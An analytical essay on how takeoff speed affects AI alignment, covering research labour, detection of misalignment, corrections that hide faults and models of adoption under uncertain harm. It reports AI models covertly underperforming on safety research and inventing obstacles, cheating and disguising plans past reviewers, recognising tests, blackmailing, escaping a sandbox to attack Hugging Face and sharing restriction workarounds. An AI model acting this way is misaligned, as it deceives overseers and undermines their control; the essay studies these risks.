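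AI companies already use a lot of AI labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If 300 safety researchers had the same ratio, and an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the researchers and their agents would together supply about 3,000 researcher-years in 18 months. But an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. The ratio also covers all of OpenAI's research, and the ratio for safety research could be lower because a company can assign nearly all of its agents to capabilities.

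The number of human researchers may itself depend on the speed of takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that in a fast takeoff the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so people already worried about existential risk do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, he argues, powerful AI is a major industry before AGI arrives. Ordinary products then show many of the same alignment problems, and companies have many people work on them for commercial reasons.

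Shlegeris expects those companies to try the simple versions of several alignment methods without prompting. For example, a company that uses AI to answer questions will naturally use its current system to help evaluate the next one. He worries that the people in charge will not be cautious enough or will fail to plan ahead, and he advises early researchers to look for the problems that industry will neglect.

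If researchers joined at a steady rate during the six-year takeoff, raising their number from 300 to 900, they would supply 3,600 researcher-years instead of 1,800. That is still less than the 4,950 in the example with AI labour, but the gap is much smaller.

However a forecaster defines takeoff, the effect Shlegeris describes also depends on what people see before it starts. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter by August 2026 asking the US government to support the tools needed to pace AI development. The group's median forecasts put the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. So some of the attention Shlegeris associates with a slow takeoff came before the period the group measures, and a short interval after the Automated Coder would not undo it.

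### Research that has to happen in sequence

Counting researcher-years assumes that 3,000 people can do in one year what 300 do in ten. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is wrong for much of alignment. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

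In this model, researchers finish nothing during the 18-month takeoff, despite 4,950 researcher-years of labour, because even the parallel pieces take five years. During the six-year takeoff, 300 researchers finish all the parallel work with a third of that labour, but none of the sequential work. They can finish the sequential work only if they start long before takeoff.

The years before takeoff therefore matter as much for sequential research as the years within it. In Davidson's example, the takeoff that was two years shorter also ended three years later, which would give sequential research three more years. Soares is concerned with the total time left before AGI. He wrote the post to argue against researchers who justify advancing capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment even more. In his toy model, if AGI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal, even if researchers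 get the 900 parallel person-years in exchange.

Soares places observing how current systems behave at the parallel end, because many people can do it at once. He places work that needs a new theory of minds or optimisation at the sequential end. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it. The 25-year figure is invented, and he says his real picture is more complicated.

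One commenter on the post objects that its examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, the commenter argues, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply is that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once researchers know how to do it in principle, they could use an enormous number of engineers. Another commenter finds the toy model persuasive only if alignment requires a comprehensive theory. If rougher methods are good enough to align present systems, people could use those systems to improve the methods before building the next ones.

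The dispute leaves open whether AI could get through the sequence faster. When each idea depends on the one before, adding copies of a researcher does not speed up the work, but making the researcher think faster does. An AI that thought 20 times as fast as a person would get through 25 years of thinking in 15 months.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory. Engineers have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, usually several times. Without a tool for dividing up this work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, extra staff cannot remove the wait between rounds. Progress is then limited by whichever is scarcer, labour and materials or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Epoch AI counts Anthropic's teams of coordinated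 AI agents among those means, since they let one project use more computing power at once.

Suppose each round of an alignment experiment involves training a large model, testing it and revising the method, and takes three months. An 18-month takeoff would leave time for six rounds, and a six-year takeoff for 24. More researchers could run more experiments in each round, but they would still have to wait for the results of one round before using them in the next.

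Computing power also limits the number of experiments, and AI systems that do research use it whenever they run. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs large amounts of it, either to solve a problem in advance or to monitor models in use. Safety research can also speed up capabilities. When the group models a rule that reserves 25% of computing power for safety research, it assumes that this research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power used for capability research would.

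### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI labour can replace human time in alignment research comes from problems with clear tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

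For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model with roughly two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a more capable model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

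For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. In a variation of the experiment, agents optimised for only one benchmark, and their results did not generalise. The results therefore still depended heavily on which benchmarks people chose.

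For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents overtook after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because luck probably raised the agents' best score, which was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They propose that people choose how to measure a fault, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

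Another experiment is closer to what would happen during takeoff, when each model might help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

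These results support the idea that AI can fit a lot of research into a short takeoff, at least for faults people already know how to measure. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues also note that their experiments were unusually quick. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, and studying them could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

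### Whether people can trust the research

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, though some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the benchmarks made false success fairly easy to recognise.

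Much alignment research has no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research done by AIs could lead developers to deploy a misaligned model even if none of the AIs is deliberately sabotaging the work. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Developers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do catastrophic harm and see whether it does, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, and people are systematically bad at some of these judgements.

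If an AI is trained to win human approval, the errors left in its work will tend to be ones people overlook. Its mistakes may also differ from human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look. In other sciences, later experiments often expose an error, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment, it could be exposed by the deployment of a misaligned model.

They also expect errors in one piece of AI research to recur in others, because the AI researchers share training data and internal parameters. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it passes all three 0.8% of the time. If all three have the same blind spot, it passes them all 20% of the time, and it would pass thirty tests with that blind spot just as often.

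In Gan's model, S stands for actual protection, so developers who overestimate it underestimate the hazard. If they think S is 3 when it is really 1, the hazard rate is 7.4 times as high as they believe, and they may advance to a stronger AI model that they would otherwise have delayed.

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, are more concerned that misaligned AI systems doing research could corrupt their successors, a danger that Chan and colleagues also describe. These systems could tamper with a successor's training or with the tests meant to detect its faults. Human checks on AI agents inside the companies are already limited. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

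More checking would use up some of the time that AI labour saves. If reviewing a piece of research takes a fifth as long as producing it, the work of the 3,000 AI researchers in the earlier example would keep 600 people busy full time, twice the number of human researchers available.

Having AI do the checking too would remove this limit, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls full automation of alignment research a contradiction in terms. Creating the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work that people do, and that AI would either be aligned or not. The paper supports using AI for part of the work. On this view, takeoff must still take enough calendar time for people to understand what the AIs doing the research have found.

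### Knowledge that does not carry over to stronger models

In Gan's basic model, a safety method discovered at the Automated Coder stage works just as well on top-expert-dominating AI. To test this assumption, Gan also considers a case in which half of the knowledge held at the start of takeoff has lost its value by the end. In that case, a year-long pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 31%. The same pause reduces it to 15% if no knowledge is lost.

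Existing experiments provide little evidence about how much knowledge would still apply throughout a whole takeoff. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but all of these were well short of the frontier. In the experiment with Anthropic's models, the AI researcher and the model it trained had nearly the same capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a standard index. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them in later models.

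Stronger models may also have faults that weaker ones lack. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* points to several new safety failures in leading models over the previous two years that people may not have clearly anticipated. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may be too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, but could become dangerous in later models. Researchers might never encounter these faults in an extra year with weaker models, so the value of that year also depends on when in takeoff it comes.

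## Whether misalignment shows itself in time to be corrected

Developers can correct a fault only after they find it. The usual case for a long takeoff assumes that people will eventually discover misalignment, and that extra months make them more likely to do so while they can still retrain or withdraw the model.

1. The model does something that reveals the fault.
2. Someone notices.
3. Researchers work out the cause.
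4. They make a correction that still works on later, more capable models.

A longer takeoff gives misalignment more chances to show. The extra time helps much less if the model behaves well whenever it is being observed, or if correction only teaches it to hide the misalignment.

### How much a longer takeoff helps

Suppose a model has a fault from the start of takeoff, and every month there is a chance q that a sign of it appears and someone notices. Researchers then need three months to find the cause and correct it, and the correction always works. In a takeoff of T months, they succeed if they notice the fault in the first T − 3 months, so

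chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)^(T − 3)

| Monthly chance of detection (q) | Success within 18 months | Success within 36 months | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 79.4% | 96.9% | 17.5 |
| 4% | 45.8% | 74.0% | 28.2 |
| 0.5% | 7.2% | 15.2% | 8.0 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the length of takeoff helps most with faults that are moderately hard to see, because developers catch obvious faults and usually miss well-hidden ones at either length. It doesn't help with faults that developers have no chance of detecting (q = 0).

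The chance q combines the first two steps. If a sign appears in half of all months and people notice one sign in five, q is 10%. It could also be much lower. Anthropic's reviewers see only about one in 2,000 of the records that its monitors flag. If a fault showed up in ten flagged records a month and reviewers picked records at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it each month. Reviewers presumably start with the most alarming records, so the chance is higher than that for blatant misbehaviour and lower for anything subtle.

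In reality, q would also change during takeoff. Better monitoring would raise it, while research that people cannot follow would lower it. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and an OpenAI Foundation board member, expects large parts of AI development to soon become extremely hard for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then depend on AI to review other AI. If q falls as models improve, the late months of takeoff add less to the chance of detection than the table implies.

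### Delays in noticing incidents

Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take a company to learn what its AI agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident involving Australia's Medicare portal took place on June 18, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

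In a third case, also in June, OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the internet but not write to it found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the outside researchers who uncovered this counted 18,000 posts and found that the activity collapsed a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because OpenAI intervened.

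Delays of this length would only slightly reduce the chance of success in an 18-month takeoff. If q is 10% and noticing a sign takes two extra months, the chance falls from 79.4% to 74.6%. But delays are known only for incidents that someone eventually noticed. All three incidents also affected computers outside OpenAI, whose owners or visitors could find traces. An agent that quietly did poor work inside the company would leave nothing for outsiders to find.

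These are also delays in noticing incidents, not in correcting the goals behind them. OpenAI could stop the agents on the wiki without changing whatever in their training had led them to cheat. The dates therefore give some evidence about the second step and almost none about the fourth.

### From a sign to its cause

People may see a sign of misalignment and still not know what it means. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a problem OpenAI found in its GPT-6 Astra model. On safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers using the model noticed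 the behaviour.

OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not have the problem.

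The evaluation showed that the wording of the task mattered, but not why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that a simpler explanation is that Astra finds these tasks suspicious but does not want to refuse openly. If Astra misunderstands what the tasks are for, clarifying their purpose might be enough to correct the underperformance, but this would not change its goals if it is trying to hold back safety research. More time would allow more experiments to distinguish between these explanations, and how quickly those experiments succeed depends on how productive safety research is.

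Tests become less informative when a model can recognise them. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also said that if a government tried to shut down a more capable system, the system could deliberately leave the public unsure whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing AI.

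### Corrections that hide the fault

Developers can try to correct cheating by penalising it in training, but Christiano argued in the same series, the Hinton Lectures, that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. He calls the existing fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers may therefore have to slow down or stop.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model of training to work out when penalising cheating removes it and when it only hides it. The penalty applies only to cheating that a monitor detects, so it favours any behaviour that avoids detection, honest or not. The outcome depends on how confident the system is that it can solve the task.

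Suppose, with invented numbers, that success at a task earns a system a reward of 10, and that a penalty for open cheating reduces this by 4 on average. Open cheating is then worth 6. Hidden cheating avoids the penalty but takes effort worth 2, so it is worth 8. Honest work is worth 9 on a task the system has a 90% chance of solving honestly, and 3 on a task where that chance is 30%. The system therefore does best by working honestly on the first task and hiding its cheating on the second. Before the penalty, open cheating was worth 10 and was the best option on both. The monitor would show cheating disappearing from both tasks, although it had stopped only on the first.

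Honest work earns no reward on an impossible task. Hochberg finds that when cheating and hiding it take little effort, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating on such tasks. Instead of relying on penalties alone, developers can withdraw the reward for cheating, or reward the system for honestly reporting that it cannot solve the task. In Hochberg's model, neither always selects for concealment. The model shows that a penalty can produce hidden cheating under plausible conditions, but not how often real training meets them.

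A longer takeoff helps much less if failed corrections hide the misalignment. Suppose q is 10% and each correction has a 50% chance of working. If a failed correction leaves the fault as visible as before, developers can notice it again and retry. Doubling takeoff from 18 to 36 months then raises their chance of success from 48.9% to 76.8%. If a failed correction hides the fault for good, developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. The same doubling then raises their chance of success only from 39.7% to 48.5%, and no takeoff, however long, could raise it above 50%.

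Researchers are trying to correct the reasoning behind misbehaviour as well as its visible results. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a technique from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that it told them not to open. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire instead uses a probe, a tiny model that reads signals inside a larger one, to reward the larger model for solving the task in the right way. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has so far tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

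A model might also learn to satisfy a probe without giving up the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and found that some problems remained in models that a probe had scored as clean. Scoring the same outputs with internal representations that stayed fixed during training revealed some of these problems, but others appeared only in checks of the model's behaviour. This is a reason to keep at least one test out of training, so that the model has no chance to adapt to it.

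A correction can also fix the fault it targets and leave others in place. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes Anthropic's work on a test in which Claude sometimes used blackmail. Training on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and more recent models score at or near zero. Anthropic has since found four other worrying behaviours in tests of AI agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. The paper concludes that the motive behind the blackmail has reappeared in other forms. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the new behaviours may have separate causes and Anthropic may have found them by testing more widely. Either way, a score of zero on the blackmail test is little evidence that a model is free of the other behaviours.

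### Warnings from weaker models

On a more hopeful view, gradual progress lets developers find faults in weaker models that resemble the dangerous faults of stronger ones. A model can probably cheat before it can cheat undetected. If abilities grow in small steps, some models will cheat clumsily enough to be caught, and developers can study the fault while the damage is still reversible.

Commercial incentives also favor correction, because customers do not want a product that lies to them. In the discussion under *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, one participant expects developers to fix flagrant lying and cheating through ordinary debugging. Both are easy to detect, so developers can train against them as they train for correct answers. Another also expects fixes soon, but thinks it matters more whether developers will have to solve the problem in general before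 they can reach extreme capabilities. If patches are enough to get them there, commercial pressure will not produce a general solution.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the hopeful view, because it was a warning that came while people could still act on it. According to a summary published with Christiano's lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano mentions the attack because it alarms him, and he thinks building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry something like a 50% risk of takeover.

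Minor cheating may warn of more serious misalignment. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites research in which models that learned to exploit the scoring of coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. In one evaluation, the models tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. If that pattern holds generally, developers could learn how serious misalignment arises by studying minor cheating. But this helps only if they correct the general tendency, because a patch that stops only the cheating would also remove the warning.

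People can also misread a warning. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicts some warning signs before a disaster, but says they could easily be confusing and ambiguous, in a fast-moving situation where companies have strong incentives to release powerful systems quickly. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately.

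Progress can be gradual without being slow. A developer that releases a slightly better model every month for 18 months produces as many intermediate models as one that releases a model every two months for three years, and both might see the same precursors. But if a correction takes three months, the first developer will have released three more models before the correction is ready, and the second only one or two. A longer takeoff therefore helps developers act on precursors even when it does not produce more of them, provided slow progress has not made the developers complacent.

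### The economics of learning about harm

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt AI when it does not yet know how harmful AI will be. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the risks over time. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies do not adopt at the best rate when others bear part of the damage.

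Joshua Gans (a different economist from Li Gan, who built the hazard model) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption delays the discovery. Gans concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

A 2024 manuscript of Gans's paper traces the disagreement to a single assumption, using a two-period model. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. A planner starts with a belief about how likely AI is to be harmful and chooses a level of adoption, x, between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this by the second period with probability x, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely. In Gans's version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption,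 which Gans calls "lab learning", the probability is a constant, λ, that does not depend on adoption.

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an example in which b is 1, d is 2, λ is 0.6 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

| Planner's initial belief that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning from use, reversible adoption | Learning from use, irreversible adoption | Learning from time alone, irreversible adoption |
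|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 52% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

A planner who thinks AI is 52% likely to be harmful expects to lose 0.04 by adopting it fully in the first period. But adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and if the planner can then stop, the 48% chance of a safe second period is worth 0.43. If the planner cannot reverse adoption, harmful AI keeps causing damage, so a smaller trial is better. If time alone reveals the harm, a trial adds no information, and waiting is better whether or not adoption can be reversed.

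Researchers can study a model's internal workings without releasing it, but some faults appear only when many agents work on real tasks for a long time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator first decides whether developers may release a system immediately or must test it in a sandbox, then uses the test results to decide whether to allow its release or withdraw it. For AI agents, this works only if the sandbox contains them, and in the attack on Hugging Face the sandbox failed to do so.

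Gans's argument is also about harms that leave a second period in which to respond, and his examples are lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. People would have no such period after an irreversible loss of human control. His result therefore supports using today's models widely and watching them closely, but it does not justify testing whether a model would take control by building one that could. Developers could learn by using existing models more while delaying stronger ones, though the extra use would add some state hazard.

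*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. It learns from each increase in scale and from the passage of time. These two sources can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after enough time at a given scale, and new evidence can change how people interpret old results. The company may bear too little of the harm or collect too much of the gain, and it may know things that a regulator does not.

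Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company has learned privately and however much it favours risk within the model. With a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Holding back lets the regulator still stop at a low level if bad news arrives.

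An adaptive speed limit does not by itself imply a long takeoff, because the cap could rise quickly if the evidence were good and stay in place for years if it were bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be for AI. The June 2026 version of their paper came out a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In it, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a lot.

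Each of these arguments applies to misalignment only if months without any sign of it are evidence against it. Gans makes this assumption explicit by having the planner conclude that damage is less likely if none appears. That is reasonable for a side effect, but a misaligned model may behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a model has no serious fault, a 25% chance that it has one they would have a 10% chance of detecting each month, and a 25% chance that it has one they cannot detect. After 18 months without a sign, they should be 63% confident that the model has no serious fault. After 36 months, they should be 66% confident, and further waiting can never raise their confidence above two-thirds.

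## When alignment difficulty does not depend on speed

Finding a fault early helps only if developers can finish the research needed to correct it. Alignment difficulty is the amount of research needed to make AI of a given capability reliably aligned. People who say it doesn't depend on takeoff speed may mean that fast and slow takeoffs require the same amount of work, or that developers are equally likely to finish the work in either. The first claim can be true while the second is false, because a slower takeoff gives developers more time to do the same work.

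### Work required and work done

Let D be the work that alignment requires and W(T) the work that people and AI systems complete in a takeoff of length T, both in researcher-years. Developers fail if the work required exceeds the work done, so

chance of failure = P(D > W(T))

W(T) depends on how many researchers there are, how much AI labour they can use and how much of the research has to happen in sequence. Even if D is independent of T, the chance of failure still depends on T through W(T).

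Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, and considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The required work, D, then has a 25% chance of being between 1 and 10 researcher-years, a 25% chance of being between 10 and 100, and so on. If W researcher-years of work are done, the chance of success is log₁₀(W)/4, which is 50% for 100 researcher-years and 57.5% for 200.

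Every doubling within the range adds 7.5 percentage points, so each additional researcher-year adds less than the one before. The 101st adds about 0.11 points and the 1,001st about 0.011. To raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, developers would need to do 40 times as much work, for a total of about 4,000 researcher-years.

This forecaster has ruled out both trivial and hopeless cases. Someone less confident might give a 30% chance that alignment is trivial, so that any takeoff is long enough, and a 30% chance that no takeoff is long enough. If the remaining 40% covers the range from 100 to 10,000 researcher-years, or two orders of magnitude, a doubling within that range raises the chance of success by 0.40 × 0.301/2, or about 6 percentage points. The chance of success would stay between 30% and 70% however short or long the takeoff was.

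In an earlier example, a six-year takeoff with 300 people provided 1,800 researcher-years, while an 18-month takeoff with plentiful AI labour provided 4,950. The less confident forecaster would give developers a 55% chance of success in the six-year takeoff and 64% in the 18-month one. The longer takeoff is riskier even though D is the same in both.

A forecaster's overall risk estimate doesn't show how much weight they give to takeoff duration. The three forecasters below all give a 50% chance of success if developers complete 100 researcher-years of work.

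| Belief about the work required | Success with 100 researcher-years | Success with 200 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Either trivial or out of reach, with equal chances | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | 50% | 57.5% |
| 50 to 200 researcher-years, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | 50% | 100% |

The forecaster in the top row would have no reason to change their estimate after learning that takeoff would last twice as long and allow twice as much work, but the forecaster in the bottom row would become certain of success.

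### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed spreading D evenly on a logarithmic scale. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, he asks how to prioritize problems when nobody knows even roughly how much work they need. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, creating superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values.

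He assumes that each problem has a threshold D. People solve it completely once they have spent D resources, and not at all before. If x is the smallest plausible value of D and y the largest, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

A flat line on a logarithmic scale is justified as a crude approximation to the smooth, wide probability curve that someone should have if they are unsure of D's order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test of whether a person is uncertain enough, which is that no range from X to 10X contains more than 30% of their probability. A forecaster who spreads D from 1 to 10,000, with 25% in each such range, passes this test, but someone who is sure that D lies between 50 and 200 fails it, and the wide, flat curve would be badly wrong for them.

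*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same assumption to compare problems, with a baseline of a 10% chance of a solution per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. According to the post, most problems that people can solve in theory are probably at least that tractable. The 6 and 7.5 points in the examples above are within this range. This does not apply to problems without a solution, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

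Cotton-Barratt's approximation can mislead when people know that a problem needs some minimum amount of work. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 researcher-years of routine work, such as building monitoring systems, plus an unknown part that could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000. Doubling the total work from 500 to 1,000 researcher-years then keeps the chance of success at zero, because the routine work uses all of it. Doubling it again to 2,000 leaves 1,000 for the unknown part and raises the chance to 75%. The chance of success also jumps at 100,000 researcher-years if people know a slow but reliable method that takes that much work. Someone who expected 7.5 points from every doubling would undervalue the last months before such a jump.

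Alignment may also consist of several problems. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent difficulty between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, and developers must solve all of them. With 100 researcher-years per problem, they have a 0.1% chance of solving all ten, and doubling the work raises it only to 0.4%. Doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years per problem raises the chance from 46% to 100%. Extra time barely improves the odds until developers have done most of the work, but greatly improves them after that. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers who solve the first few parts of a problem may learn little about how hard the rest are, since a single part can contain nearly all the difficulty.

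Work done before takeoff reduces the value of a longer takeoff. If researchers have already completed 1,000 researcher-years, 300 people would bring the total to 1,450 in an 18-month takeoff and to 1,900 in a 36-month one. For a single problem with D between 1 and 10,000, the chance of success rises only from 79% to 82%, because doubling the length of takeoff does not double the total work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) recommends working on existential risk early, before more people join, partly because of diminishing returns.

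One condition in the 2014 post is that people would recognise a solution, and this condition is harder to meet for alignment than for fusion. If it holds, spending 100 researcher-years without finding a solution shows that D is above 100. The flat curve then runs from 100 to 10,000 instead of from 1 to 10,000, and the chance that the next 100 researcher-years succeed is 15%. But if a misaligned model can hide its faults, developers may not know whether they have reached D. They might stop at 100 researcher-years because their tests look good, even though they needed 1,000, and a longer takeoff would then not increase W(T).

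### Holding risk constant while takeoff doubles

In Gan's hazard model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard gradually, so there is no threshold for success, but a modeller can still choose duration and risk separately. In the main scenario, Gan adjusts the speed of capability research until a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, then adjusts the overall level of hazard until the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One variant repeats both adjustments for a 36-month takeoff with the same 75% risk. Others keep the takeoff at 18 months and lower the risk to 25%, 10% or 5%.

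Gan describes 36 months as a slow case. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for the interval run from 9 to 18 months, though their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Researchers in Gan's model accumulate safety knowledge throughout takeoff. By the end, they have enough to cut the hazard to about a fifth in an 18-month takeoff and about a twentieth in a 36-month one. To keep the risk at 75% when takeoff doubles, Gan has to make the AI systems themselves more dangerous. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 9.08 a month in the longer takeoff and 2.82 in the shorter one. At a constant rate of 9.08 a month, catastrophe would take just over three days on average, compared with about 11 days at 2.82.

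The 36-month variant therefore has both a longer takeoff and a harder alignment problem. Gan's equations also give the result when only the duration changes.

| Full-speed takeoff | Danger of AI systems before any safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | As in the main scenario | 75% |
| 36 months | Higher, chosen to keep the risk constant | 75% |
| 36 months | As in the main scenario | about 35% |

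The fall to 35% assumes that a month of safety research is as productive as in the main scenario. If the research achieved nothing, the longer takeoff would be more dangerous than the shorter one, because people would spend more time with dangerous models. Neither 36-month figure is evidence about real AI. Someone who learns that takeoff will take 36 months still has to judge whether the duration is evidence of how dangerous the systems are.

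In Gan's variant, doubling takeoff also does little to ease the regulator's problem. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling and to delay no capability milestone by more than a year. In the 18-month scenario, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In the 36-month variant, the minimum is 50%. Developers have up to 48 months instead of 30, but they also need more safety knowledge because the final model is more dangerous and the hazard ceiling is lower.

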